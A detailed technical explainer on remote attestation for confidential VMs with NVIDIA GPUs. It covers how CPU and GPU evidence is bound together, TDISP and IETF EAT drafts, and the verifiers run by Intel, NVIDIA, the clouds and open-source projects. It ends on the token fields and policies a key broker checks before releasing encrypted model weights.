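The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU is the main defence. When they agree on keys through SPDM, the GPU signs the exchange with a certified key. A simulated GPU has no such key, so it cannot complete the exchange if the driver checks the certificate properly. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an IETF draft on evidence from devices attached to confidential VMs, explains that SPDM depends on the host only to deliver its messages.

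The operator could forward the key exchange to machine B as well. Machine B's GPU would then hold the session keys, and the weights would travel there encrypted. The company would be wrong about where its model was running, but the host on machine A still couldn't read the weights.

It would be more dangerous if one GPU completed the key exchange and another supplied the report. The operator could use a GPU with an extracted secret key or vulnerable firmware for the session, and obtain the report from a healthy GPU on machine B. To prevent this, something must connect the report to the session that will carry the weights.

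The signature on the report does not appear to link it to the key exchange. According to Poirier and colleagues, a measurement signature under SPDM 1.3.2 covers the messages in which the two sides agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms, followed by the measurement requests and responses. Their list does not include the key exchange. NVIDIA's published claims have no field for a session either. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the key exchange and attestation as consecutive steps but do not describe a cryptographic link between them.

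Software in the VM can link the GPU report to the encrypted session by requesting the report through that session, or by confirming that both trace back to the same GPU identity key. A remote verifier cannot observe either check and can only confirm which driver and attestation program the VM booted with. The company would therefore have to examine that software for one of these checks before approving its measurements. NVIDIA's documentation does not establish that its driver performs such a check, so the company should not assume that a GPU report belongs to the session in use.

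### Attaching the GPU directly through TDISP

TDISP, the direct-attachment protocol, moves much of this work into hardware. On the CPU side, Intel implements it as TDX Connect and AMD as SEV-TIO. Both are meant to let a device exchange data with the VM's private memory without bounce buffers.

The host first assigns the GPU to the VM and configures it, as it would on an ordinary server. Trusted code on the CPU's side then opens an SPDM session with the GPU and uses it to set up keys for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a PCIe feature that encrypts traffic in hardware at each end of the link. Next, the GPU locks its configuration. Poirier and colleagues explain that from this point the device's firmware prevents untrusted parties from changing the interface, the part of the device that the VM uses.

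Locking also makes the device interface report available as evidence. The report describes the interface's settings and the memory ranges through which the VM will control the device. The VM can compare these ranges with those the host provided, to make sure its commands will reach the device it has checked. The VM also obtains the GPU's signed measurements and has them appraised, either locally or by an outside verifier. If all the checks pass, the VM accepts the GPU, the interface enters its running state, and the CPU lets the GPU access the VM's private memory.

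With TDISP, the VM can check that a report comes from the GPU that holds the keys to machine A's encrypted link by comparing the identity in the report with the identity that authenticated the SPDM session. If the operator presents machine B's report while machine A's GPU is on the link, the identities differ and the check fails. If the operator instead sets up the link keys with machine B's GPU, only that GPU can decrypt the traffic, so the operator would have to extend the PCIe connection to machine B for the system to work. The model would then be running on the GPU that signed the report, wherever that GPU was.

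This binding assumes that the CPU's trusted code and the GPU's firmware both implement the protocol correctly. Poirier and colleagues warn that faulty hardware or an inadequate implementation could allow side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Their draft does not cover moving a running VM between hosts, because SPDM does not yet address it.

A remote verifier needs evidence that the VM used TDISP, and the draft by Poirier and colleagues defines a format for that evidence. A program inside the VM, the lead attester, receives the verifier's nonce and passes it to the CPU platform and every attached device. It then collects their evidence, places the device evidence in a structure called a Device Assignment Token, and signs the whole collection with its own key.

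Some parts of the format are optional, so how much the verifier learns independently depends on what the lead attester includes. The lead attester may leave out the device interface report. It may also leave out the device's signature over its measurements, along with the nonces and message record that a third party needs to check that signature. Without these, the verifier must trust the lead attester for the measurements. The format also has entries for older devices that cannot attest, and these need only a vendor number and a device number, so a device's presence in a token doesn't prove that the device signed anything.

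The device interface report has no signature field in this format. The VM receives it from the device through SPDM, and the lead attester signs it as part of the collection. So even with TDISP, the remote verifier relies on the CPU's evidence to show that an approved lead attester was running in the VM. TDISP's advantage is that it gives the VM a hardware-protected connection to examine.

The draft also lets the lead attester check a device locally and report its conclusions in the same format. Poirier and colleagues acknowledge that the recipient may not always be able to tell whether it has received raw evidence or a result. With raw evidence, the company can check NVIDIA's signature itself, but with a result it must rely on a check inside the VM.

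The format is not yet a standard. Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the IETF's attestation working group to decide by 11 September whether to adopt it. The group had adopted it by 25 September, when it replaced the draft by Poirier and colleagues with a version under its own name.

### What NVIDIA's hardware supports

The company probably can't use TDISP with its H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell that requires a compatible CPU and supported firmware and driver releases. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also let IDE traffic through.

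Customers could not immediately use Blackwell's hardware capability. The same white paper, last updated in August 2025, says elsewhere that systems with B100 or B200 GPUs can use this kind of encryption "in the future". Release notes from that month (NVIDIA, 2025) list the confidential modes for a single B200 and a single RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, both with a bounce buffer.

In June 2026, Schambach and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA did not yet support TDX Connect or AMD's equivalent for its confidential GPUs. They relied on NVIDIA's 2025 release notes for version 590 of its software, so their statement is not direct evidence about later releases. A company buying Blackwell servers should ask the supplier which exact combination of CPU, firmware and driver supports TDISP, and plan to use bounce buffers unless the supplier can name one.

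Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's platform after Blackwell, combines Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs, both made by NVIDIA. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that NVIDIA designed it to encrypt data travelling between CPUs and GPUs across an entire rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the system runs nearly as fast as it would without encryption because of NVLink and NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own links between chips.

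TDISP is part of the PCIe standard, so encryption on those links is not evidence that they support it. Vera Rubin might achieve a similar binding another way, but a customer would need to know how the CPU authenticates the GPU and which evidence records the result. The format by Poirier and colleagues currently covers PCIe devices and would need an extension for other kinds of link.

For an Intel server with an H100, the practical choice is therefore to combine the digest with a local check. The company's measured software would examine the GPU, confirm that the report and the session belong to the same device, and put a digest of the report into the quote.

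### A signed inventory of the whole server

The draft *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, September 2026) proposes one signed document that covers every device in a server. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is an IETF standard for signed claims about a device, and a profile fixes the choices that the standard leaves open. According to the draft, a verifier must currently contact each device separately and reconstruct the server from the answers. Sun and Golizadeh Mojarad work at Microsoft, and Krishnamurthy works at NVIDIA.

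In their design, the lead attester is part of the server platform, such as its root of trust, the component on which the platform's other security checks depend. The lead attester signs a token containing the verifier's 32-byte nonce, its identity, measurements of itself and the platform's firmware, and a SHA-384 digest for each device. Each digest has a label, such as env.gpu.0, for the device's expected place in the server. The devices' full evidence accompanies the token, with its original signatures intact.

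A separate program, the collector, gathers the evidence and gives the lead attester the labels and digests. Sun and colleagues treat the collector as untrusted. It can leave out a device or attach the wrong label, but it cannot forge a device's signature or the lead attester's. Suppose the operator's collector on machine A obtains machine B's GPU report for N and labels it env.gpu.0. The verifier would go through six steps:

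| Step | What the verifier checks | Result for machine B's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bundle has the required format and uses the required algorithms. | Passes, because machine A's lead attester built a normal token. |
| 2 | The certificate matches the fingerprint in the signed part of the token and leads to a root the verifier already accepts. The lead attester's signature is valid. | Passes, because machine A's lead attester is genuine. |
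| 3 | The token contains N and identifies the right profile. The lead attester's identity and measurements are acceptable. | Passes, because these values describe machine A. |
| 4 | The token and the attached evidence list the same labels, and every digest matches. | Passes, because the collector supplied the digest of machine B's report. |
| 5 | Each device's own signature and certificates are valid, and its evidence contains N. | Passes, because machine B's GPU signed N. |
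| 6 | The identity that each device proved is the one expected for its label. | Fails if the verifier's records assign a different GPU to env.gpu.0. |

The borrowed report passes the check of the lead attester's signature. Only the last step can detect it, and that step needs a trusted record of which GPU belongs in machine A. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their profile cannot detect this substitution without such a record. The record also has to list every device that should be present. Otherwise, the collector could leave a GPU out of both the token and the attached evidence, and the two lists would still match.

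The verifier has to complete the fifth step even when the digests match. A digest shows that the lead attester signed for a particular set of bytes, but the untrusted collector may have written those bytes itself. The device's signature shows where the evidence came from. The device must also include N in what it signs, or the collector could attach an old GPU report to a new platform token.

Keeping the original signatures limits the damage if someone steals the lead attester's key. The thief could invent platform measurements and produce a token for any collection of devices, so the binding would be worthless. But the thief couldn't forge a report from a GPU whose key remained safe. Sun and colleagues also recommend requiring SPDM 1.2 or later where the verifier needs proof of the negotiated protocol settings, because the measurement signature in earlier versions does not cover them.

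The profile ties a device's identity to a label, but Sun and colleagues state that it does not prove which physical connector the device occupies or prevent someone from relaying messages on the bus. Even with a perfect record, an operator could move the GPU that belongs in machine A to another server and forward its answers. The GPU would still prove the expected identity, and every step would succeed. To rule this out, a deployment would have to add a binding in the transport or the hardware.

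The profile also excludes attestation by tenants, such as the company in the example, and the use of TDISP. The lead attester describes the server, and its token does not show which confidential VM is using the GPU. To use the token for the key release, the company would have to connect the CPU that produced its VM's quote to the platform in the token. Intel's PCK certificate is specific to one processor, so a record that lists both the processor and the GPUs could make that connection. The two drafts are compatible, since the token by Sun and colleagues can carry a device token in the format by Poirier and colleagues. A third draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), covers the verdict on a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs.

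The draft by Sun and colleagues is an individual proposal in its first version, and no IETF working group has formally backed it. It also raises privacy problems. The lead attester's identity has to stay the same over time, so anyone who collects several tokens can tell which came from the same server. The labels also reveal how the operator has arranged its hardware. Sun and colleagues recommend restricting the full evidence to authorised verifiers and giving the relying party only the result it needs.

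Sun and colleagues leave the format of the record of which devices belong together to separate specifications, and do not cover who should write it. A server manufacturer could sign one at the factory, but it would go out of date when a technician replaced a failed GPU. The cloud operator knows about every replacement and could easily keep the record current. But the company wants attestation so that it does not have to trust the operator about what is inside the server, and an operator that could edit the record could also list machine B's GPU as part of machine A.

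## Who checks the evidence and issues the verdict?

The company can send the CPU's quote and the GPU's report to one online service, use a separate verifier for each chip, or run the checks on its own machine. A service that returns a single verdict may not have checked both chips itself, because it can pass the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and repeat NVIDIA's answer. The company therefore needs to know who checked each chip's evidence.

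### Intel Trust Authority's combined check

The single call that starts Intel's combined check hides several steps from the application, as Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues of Intel and NVIDIA explain. According to Intel, the steps run as follows:

1. The client, running in the confidential VM, requests evidence from both chips. The CPU's side returns the quote, and NVIDIA's driver returns a report and certificate chain for each GPU.
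2. The client combines the evidence and sends it to Intel Trust Authority.
3. Intel's service verifies the quote.
4. It forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, NVIDIA's online verifier, which returns its own signed token.
5. Intel's service checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token and copies the contents into a GPU section of the combined token, next to the CPU section.
6. It signs the combined token and returns it to the client, which can present it to the key broker.

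Intel issues its own verdict on the CPU but relays NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU. By checking NVIDIA's certificate, Intel confirms that the GPU verdict came from the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Intel does not repeat NRAS's comparison of the GPU's measurements with the reference values, so it does not confirm that the verdict is correct.

Intel's sample token names NRAS as the issuer of each GPU's result, but it includes NVIDIA's results as ordinary fields without NVIDIA's signature. A broker that receives only this token can verify Intel's signature but must trust Intel to have copied NVIDIA's results correctly.

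The combined token also doesn't prove that the two chips share a machine. Intel collects the two pieces of evidence independently, and its architecture allows the GPU to be on a remote server, as long as NVIDIA's driver runs there too. The company still needs one of the bindings described in the previous section.

One request covers at most eight GPUs, so a job that runs on several eight-GPU servers needs several requests, and the company has to decide whether one failure should stop the whole job. Intel's client for the C programming language also produces an error if any GPU in the machine is an unsupported model.

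Intel's documented request format has fields for GPU evidence but none for NVSwitch evidence. This matters on an eight-GPU Hopper server in protected PCIe mode, where the switches can read the GPUs' traffic. To have the switches checked, the company would have to send their evidence to NRAS separately or run NVIDIA's multi-GPU tool inside the VM.

### What NRAS does and where it runs

NRAS runs the certificate, revocation and measurement checks described earlier and signs the result. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, NRAS became generally available in July 2023, when it supported only the H100. NVIDIA added early versions of multi-GPU and switch attestation in August 2024 and Blackwell support in January 2025.

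NVIDIA says it runs NRAS in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud". A properly attested enclave would let customers confirm which code checks their GPUs' evidence, and would prevent the cloud provider from altering that code. However, NVIDIA's introduction to the service does not name the cloud provider or the type of enclave, or explain how customers could attest it, so a company relying on this description has to trust NVIDIA's claim.

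NVIDIA also collects the IP address each request comes from, along with the GPU's unique identity and certificates. It uses this data to provide the service and for security and debugging, and promises to delete it when it is no longer needed. When a request comes through Intel, NVIDIA presumably sees Intel's IP address instead of the company's, but the evidence still identifies the GPU.

NVIDIA can change its rules for what passes. Until December 2024, NRAS accepted a GPU even if the certificate for its reference values was on hold, the status NVIDIA uses to mark pre-release drivers. NRAS then began rejecting these GPUs unless the request expressly allowed them. A server with a pre-release driver could therefore start failing attestation even though nothing on it had changed. Intel's customers would also receive the new result, because Intel relays NRAS's verdict.

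### When NRAS is slow or unavailable

When NRAS is down, Intel withholds the whole token, even if the CPU's quote is valid. This is safe because the broker never receives a partial verdict that it might treat as complete. But an outage at NVIDIA can then stop the company from starting its model on a new server. A server that already holds the decryption key can keep running unless the company requires it to attest again.

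A slow answer can have the same effect if the nonce expires. Both chips have signed evidence containing that nonce, so the client can't resend the old evidence. To retry, as Intel recommends, the client has to obtain a new nonce and collect a new quote and new GPU reports.

NVIDIA's service-level agreement (2025) targets 99 percent availability per calendar month for customers with a paid confidential computing subscription. In a 30-day month, that allows 7.2 hours of downtime. Actual downtime could be longer, because NVIDIA does not count gaps of less than 15 minutes or any maintenance, planned or unplanned. It measures availability by whether the service's health-check address responds without a server error, so slow attestation would not necessarily count as downtime. The only remedy is a credit that extends the subscription.

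NVIDIA also offers a free version for research and development, "AS-IS" and without the service-level agreement (NVIDIA, 2025).

Customers who send a single request to Intel's service still depend on both Intel and NVIDIA, and may need an NVIDIA account. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025, and that it would limit the rate of requests without one. Customers can include their NVIDIA key in the request to Intel, which forwards it to NRAS. Intel strongly recommends doing so for production workloads, because requests without a key have no availability guarantee and NVIDIA may slow them down.

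### Checking the GPU without NRAS

NVIDIA also publishes a Python verifier that customers can run themselves and that supports one or more GPUs. The company discourages using it as a standalone tool in production and recommends using it through NVIDIA's attestation software kit.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a setup in which local software collects and checks the evidence. The software makes no live request to NRAS, but it still contacts the RIM service for reference values and the OCSP service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificates. The ordinary local check therefore fails on a server with no internet access.

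The company controls where the comparison runs, but NVIDIA still decides what correct firmware looks like and which certificates remain valid. If NVIDIA published a reference value for malicious firmware, both NRAS and the local verifier would accept that firmware. Running the verifier locally does protect the company against a fault or break-in that affects only NRAS.

NVIDIA recommends its own service, NRAS, over the local check. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* says this option provides "the highest level of security" but gives no comparison to support the claim. One possible reason is that NRAS produces a signed result that another party can check, while a local check inside the VM is only as reliable as the VM's software. That advantage would disappear if the company using the VM ran the local verifier on its own machine and sent it the evidence from the server.

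Organisations with isolated networks can ask for Trust Outpost, which NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-premises system that stores copies of RIM and OCSP data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. The stored data allows attestation without a permanent connection, but a newly revoked certificate will continue to pass until someone updates the copy. A stored OCSP answer also can't contain a nonce the verifier has just created, so the customer would have to decide how old an answer to accept.

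Intel's combined service, Intel Trust Authority, can now also use a locally deployed NVIDIA verifier instead of sending the GPU evidence to NRAS. In this mode, Intel's service carries out the GPU check, but the reference values and revocation status still come from NVIDIA. Intel is still improving how this mode handles errors, so failures may look different from those an application written for NRAS expects.

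### The cloud providers' verifiers

Microsoft and Google both run attestation services for their own clouds. A company that uses one of these services relies on the cloud operator to check the operator's own servers. Intel hoped to remove that dependence when it announced Project Amber.

Microsoft Azure Attestation covers SGX enclaves, virtual security chips and Azure's confidential VMs, among other things. On an AMD-based confidential VM, the CPU's report goes to the service at every boot. According to Microsoft, the resulting token releases the keys that unlock the VM's disk, so the VM boots only if the check succeeds. Microsoft also says that when a customer requests a check, confidential VMs on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX use evidence from a virtual security chip.

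The service's list does not include GPUs. According to Microsoft's guide to the available options, Azure's confidential GPU machines combine AMD CPUs with NVIDIA H100s. In Microsoft's *Secure Sensitive AI on Azure Confidential Computing with NVIDIA and Protopia*, Azure Attestation covers the confidential VM and NVIDIA's device attestation covers the GPU. A broker that released the key based on Azure's token alone would have no evidence about the GPU, unless the measured software in the VM had already checked it.

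Kostal and colleagues from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a combined format for Azure. In the draft, the GPU entry copies its status from a token that NVIDIA's verifier has produced. Microsoft would then pass on NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU, as Intel does now.

Microsoft runs the critical parts of Azure Attestation, including checking quotes and signing tokens, in an SGX enclave to reduce the need to trust its own staff. Customers can verify part of this because the certificate for the token-signing key contains an SGX quote, whose report data contains a hash of that key. Checking the quote and comparing the hash shows that the key belongs to the enclave.

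The last step is to compare the enclave's MRSIGNER value with the one Microsoft provides on request through its support page. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key that verifies the code's signature, not of the code itself. A match shows that Microsoft signed the program in the enclave, but other programs signed with the same key would also match. This check is still more than customers get from NVIDIA's introduction to NRAS, which includes no procedure for checking the service.

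Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* limits Google Cloud Attestation to VMs that use AMD SEV, an earlier technology that Google lists separately from SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The service checks a quote, a set of signed measurements, from the VM's virtual security chip. Google manages that chip, which is software, so Google supplies both the measurements and the verdict on them. Google recommends the service only to customers whose "trust model allows it".

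Google's service therefore doesn't cover the company's TDX server. For the GPU, Google Cloud provides a separate open-source tool called nvattest, which customers run inside the VM. It can collect and verify the evidence in one step, or save the evidence to a file and verify it later.

A GPU check can fail even when no one has tampered with the machine. Google warns that a known fault can cause a mismatch in measurement record 9, and advises customers to stop the VM completely and start it again. Rebooting from inside the VM does not help.

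### Trustee, Veraison and the company's own verifier

Trustee is an open-source verifier and key broker from the Confidential Containers project, which runs containerised applications inside confidential VMs. In the design that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, a workload triggers the check when it needs a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model. Software in the VM finds the active CPU and GPU protections, collects their evidence and sends it to Trustee, which releases the secret if the evidence satisfies its policy.

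NVIDIA notes that Trustee's standard installation uses NRAS, its online service, to evaluate the evidence. A company that installs Trustee to avoid relying on online verifiers could therefore still depend on NVIDIA for every GPU verdict. The company also has to run Trustee in an environment it trusts, because a cloud operator hosting Trustee on an ordinary server could change the policy or take the keys.

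NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar sequence for a VM that customers host themselves. In that design, the key broker checks both the requester's identity and the verifier's result before it releases the model key.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the version for containers, gives the platform operator a role in registering the reference values for the guest system, the workload and the GPU's state. A company that does not trust the operator should check those values itself, because a verifier accepts altered software if someone has registered that software's measurements as correct.

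Veraison, another open-source project, supplies components for building a verifier. It uses plug-ins for different kinds of evidence, so a Veraison service can verify only the chips supported by the plug-ins its operator has installed. An operator who chooses Veraison still has to decide who verifies the GPU.

The company can also write a verifier of its own. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) shows how this works in practice. Intel's combined method did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked two separate checks:

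1. The client sends a nonce to a program in the confidential VM. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and places the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the quote's report data.
2. The client verifies the quote against Intel's root certificate, and compares the measurements with known good values. It also checks the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the VM presents the same certificate.
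4. The program in the VM creates a second nonce, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready, attests it and returns the resulting token.
5. The client validates the token with NRAS and applies its own policy. If everything passes, it uploads the workload over the same connection.

In this arrangement, the client verifies the CPU's evidence and NVIDIA verifies the GPU's. The client does not choose the GPU's nonce, so it relies on the measured program in the VM to generate a fresh one and query the right GPU.

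The client no longer relies on Intel's verdict, but it still needs Intel's keys and published data to verify the quote. CENSUS considers the extra work worthwhile for customers who want tighter control or face regulatory limits, because it avoids adding an attestation service to the trusted computing base. CENSUS thinks even customers who use Intel's service should check the measurements themselves and not rely on the verdict alone.

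Intel says its combined attestation service now supports GPUs in certain clouds, but its guide does not list those clouds. Before designing a system around the service, a company would need to ask its cloud provider whether its cloud is one of them.

| Verifier | Who runs it | What it judges itself | Whose judgement it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority, combined check | Intel | The TDX virtual machine and Intel CPU. With the local option, NVIDIA GPUs as well. | NVIDIA's, for the GPU, unless the local option is on |
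| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPUs and NVSwitch chips | Nobody's |
| NVIDIA's local verifier | The customer | NVIDIA GPUs, using NVIDIA's reference values and revocation status | Nobody's |
| Azure Attestation | Microsoft | Azure confidential VMs on AMD and Intel CPUs, SGX enclaves and security chips | Nobody's for the GPU, which needs a separate check |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | VMs that use AMD SEV | Nobody's for the GPU, which needs a separate check |
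| Trustee | The customer or a party it trusts | The CPU and confidential VM. It can also check GPU measurements. | NVIDIA's, for the GPU, in the standard installation |
| Veraison | Whoever installs it | Chips for which it has plug-ins | Depends on the installation |
| A relying party's own verifier | The company | The CPU, and the GPU if the company adds a local check | NVIDIA's for the GPU, in the method that CENSUS used |

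### How long a combined check takes

Schambach and colleagues ran 100 checks of a TDX virtual machine and an H200, with Trustee as the verifier, and measured an average time of 1.16 seconds. They timed each run from when the VM started the attestation to when it received the result, so the figure includes collecting the evidence, sending it and comparing it with a policy.

A company that uses an online service should expect to wait longer than Schambach and colleagues did, because they ran Trustee on the VM's own host and stored Intel's certificates there in advance.

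The team also left out two parts of the verification. They skipped the check by Intel's verification library because the CPU was a pre-production model whose quotes lead to a different Intel root key, which the library could not accept. Trustee recognised only some of the H200's measurements, so it checked those and ignored the rest. Without these checks, the verifier could have accepted a forged quote or a GPU with altered firmware. The missing steps probably require little computation, but the published average does not include them.

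The way the GPU measurements were handled suggests that Trustee evaluated them itself instead of sending them to NRAS. If so, the result is weak evidence about the standard installation, where each check includes a request to NVIDIA.

Schambach and colleagues then timed the additional step in which their own system attests the AI application. It took 0.015 seconds on average, about 1.3 percent of the time needed to attest the CPU and GPU. The standard deviation was 0.15 seconds, ten times the average, so a few runs must have taken much longer than the rest.

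### When one verifier leads the others

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the IETF's attestation working group, gives several reasons for dividing the checking among several verifiers. Servers contain parts from different makers, and the mix changes as operators add new hardware. A chip maker may also prefer not to disclose its reference values to an outside verifier, and no single organisation may have the knowledge or money to judge every component. The draft dates from May 2026 and was set to expire on 6 November.

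In the hierarchical arrangement, a lead verifier receives all the evidence, sends each part to a component verifier that specialises in it, and combines the signed results into one. In Intel Trust Authority's usual combined check, Intel is the lead verifier and also verifies the CPU evidence, while NRAS is the component verifier for the GPU. Trustee is also the lead verifier when it uses NRAS.

In the cascaded arrangement, the verifiers form a chain. If Intel and NVIDIA used it, Intel would check the CPU's evidence and then send NVIDIA the complete evidence from both chips, together with its own result. NVIDIA would check the GPU, combine the two results and send them back to Intel for delivery. NVIDIA would therefore see the CPU's evidence, which it doesn't need to see in a hierarchy. Deshpande and colleagues also describe hybrids, in which a verifier in the chain leads its own group.

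A hierarchy depends heavily on its lead verifier. Deshpande and colleagues warn that a compromised lead verifier could approve malicious machines, combine the results wrongly or leak sensitive evidence. An attacker who controlled Intel's service and its signing key could report that the company's H100 had passed when NRAS had rejected it, or without contacting NRAS at all. The attacker could also invent the CPU's result. A compromised NRAS could do less harm, because it could approve a bad GPU but could not change Intel's judgement of the CPU.

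In a chain of verifiers, any compromised one can block or delay the process, drop evidence, or insert a false result for the part it checks. If the evidence and earlier results lack their own signatures, a compromised verifier can alter those too.

The draft requires the lead verifier to protect its signing keys in a secure environment and recommends that outsiders be able to audit its operation. Component verifiers must sign their answers, and the lead must check those signatures. This stops someone from forging NVIDIA's answer on its way to Intel, but it doesn't protect the company from a dishonest lead, because the lead itself checks the signatures.

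For the cascaded arrangement, Deshpande and colleagues recommend preserving signatures all the way to the relying party, which would also help here. If the broker received NVIDIA's original signed token along with Intel's, it could verify directly that NRAS had approved the GPU. Intel's sample token contains short digests for the individual GPUs but not NVIDIA's signed tokens. The company could obtain these by sending the GPU evidence to NRAS itself, but this would require a second request and more software in its key broker.

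## What does a passing verdict say, and what can it hide?

Intel's service can sign a combined token for a server whose CPU firmware is out of date, whose GPU has failed its measurement check, or whose virtual machine does not meet the company's policy. The signature proves only that the contents came from Intel, so the key broker has to check the token's fields before it releases the decryption key.

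The token is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed statements. It has a header that identifies the signing key, a body of named fields called claims, and a signature. The header also gives a web address for the signing certificates, but Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) recommends downloading them from Intel's published address instead. Otherwise, a forger could point the broker to the forger's own certificate.

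### Inside Intel's combined token

The token's body has a `tdx` section for the CPU and the confidential VM, and an `nvgpu` section for the GPUs. No field gives a result for both together. The closest is `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, a single true-or-false value that summarises NVIDIA's checks on all the GPUs in the request. Intel describes it as the main field to check for a pass or fail, but it covers only the GPUs. In Intel's sample token from June 2026, it is true while the `tdx` section gives the CPU's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories.

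The `tdx` section repeats the contents of the quote, including MRTD, the RTMRs and the debug setting, and adds Intel's assessment of the CPU's firmware. Its `cvm_compliance_status` field records whether MRTD matches a value that Google or Microsoft has published for its own confidential VMs. A match identifies the cloud's firmware but not the kernel or programs that the VM loaded afterwards.

The `nvgpu` section has a separate group of claims for each GPU, so the broker can see which one failed. In Intel's example, GPU-0 passes, but GPU-1 fails the measurement comparison and its driver and vBIOS versions don't match the reference manifests, so the overall result is false. Intel suggests that a relying party could use these details to decide whether to take GPU-1 out of service.

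These are the fields that matter most to the company:

| Field | Value to require | What another value could mean |
|---|---|---|
| `tdx_mrtd`, `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr2` | The measurements of the company's approved VM | The VM is running other software |
| `tdx_is_debuggable` | false | The host can read the VM's memory |
| `attester_tcb_status`, `attester_tcb_date`, `attester_advisory_ids` | Values that the company's patching rule allows | The CPU has known vulnerabilities |
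| `attester_runtime_data` | The broker's nonce and the VM's public key | The token is old or belongs to another VM |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | At least one GPU failed |
| `measres`, for each GPU | success | The GPU's firmware or settings differ from NVIDIA's reference values |
| `eat_nonce`, for each GPU | The nonce that the company expects | The GPU report is old |
| `dbgstat` and `secboot`, for each GPU | disabled and true | Someone can debug the GPU, or secure boot is off |
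| Driver and vBIOS versions | Versions on the company's list | The firmware is genuine but old |
| `hwmodel`, `ueid` and the number of GPUs | The expected model, identifiers and count | A GPU is missing or unexpected |

A broker should require `measres` to be exactly "success" and treat anything else, including a missing field, as a failure. NVIDIA lists the possible values as "success" and "fail" in the current version of its claims, but the failed GPU in Intel's example has the value "comparison-fail". A broker that refused only on "fail" would accept that GPU.

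Intel's example policies apply their conditions to every GPU in the token but don't count the GPUs, which takes a separate test. They would therefore pass a token that covered only seven of a server's eight GPUs.

### Intel can sign a token when a policy fails

The company can store its tests in Intel's service as a policy written in a rule language called Rego. According to Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), the service evaluates each policy and lists its identifier in the token as matched or unmatched. By default, it signs the token in both cases. The guide's sample token lists two matched and two unmatched policies, and shows an H100 that failed its measurement comparison.

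Intel added an option called PolicyMustMatch in April 2024. When a request sets it to true, the service issues a token only if every specified policy matches. The default is false.

If the customer specifies no policy, the service applies only a built-in default policy. For TDX, this policy checks that Intel's quoting components are genuine and up to date, but it does not check the status of the platform or the software in the VM. If the default policy fails, the service returns an error instead of a token. Intel warns customers never to rely on the default policy alone.

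A broker could overlook that no customer policy ran. According to Intel, the token includes the lists of matched and unmatched policies only when the customer has specified a policy. A broker that looked only for unmatched policies would find none in a token that had passed only the default policy. Intel's June 2026 sample token, for an out-of-date CPU, has neither list.

PolicyMustMatch doesn't solve this problem for the broker, because the option is set by whoever requests the token, which in the passport model is the client in the VM. The requester can also name the policies to apply, and Intel's *Attestation policies* (2024), a guide to the older policy format, says that these replace any policies attached to the customer's access key. A requester could therefore choose a lenient policy and get a genuine match.

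To guard against this, the broker should look for the company's own policy in the matched list and compare the policy's hash with a stored copy to check whether anyone has changed the policy since the company approved it.

Some tests have to run in the broker anyway. Intel's policies cannot evaluate `attester_runtime_data`, which holds the nonce and public key in Intel's sample. Intel's service checks this data against the hash in the quote, but only the broker can verify that it issued the nonce.

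The company should also test its policy with tokens that ought to pass and tokens that ought to fail. Intel says the examples in its newer guide are only illustrations, and one of them requires a false value for the claim that the GPU's measurements match. An example in the older guide requires a CPU status of "OK", which is not one of the six values Intel defines. Either mistake would make good machines fail.

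### A common format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

Intel's token has no field for the combined result or for whether the chips belong together. The draft format by Kostal and colleagues has fields for both. It builds on EAT Attestation Results (EAR), an IETF draft format for verdicts, and applies to Azure VMs that use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. It is meant to let relying parties use one set of rules with several verifiers.

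A token in this format has at least three entries:

- `tdx` covers the CPU and the measurements in its quote.
- `cvm_guest` covers the operating system and boot settings, using evidence from the VM's virtual security chip.
- `gpu_0` covers the first GPU, with results from NVIDIA's verifier.

Each entry has its own status, and the token has an overall status. EAR defines four levels: "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" and "none". The preferred rule in the current draft is that the overall status reflects the lowest status among the entries, but a note tells readers to check the latest EAR definition, so this rule could change.

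A separate field, `ear_all_submods_bound`, records whether all the entries are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft does not specify how to choose the value, so the broker has to know which binding method its verifier uses.

Kostal and colleagues intend a relying party to follow an all-or-nothing rule, releasing secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the others. But the binding field is optional, so a token can follow the format without it. To apply the rule, the broker has to refuse a token if the field is missing or "unknown". The field's values are text, and many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, even the word "false", so the broker should check that the value is exactly "true".

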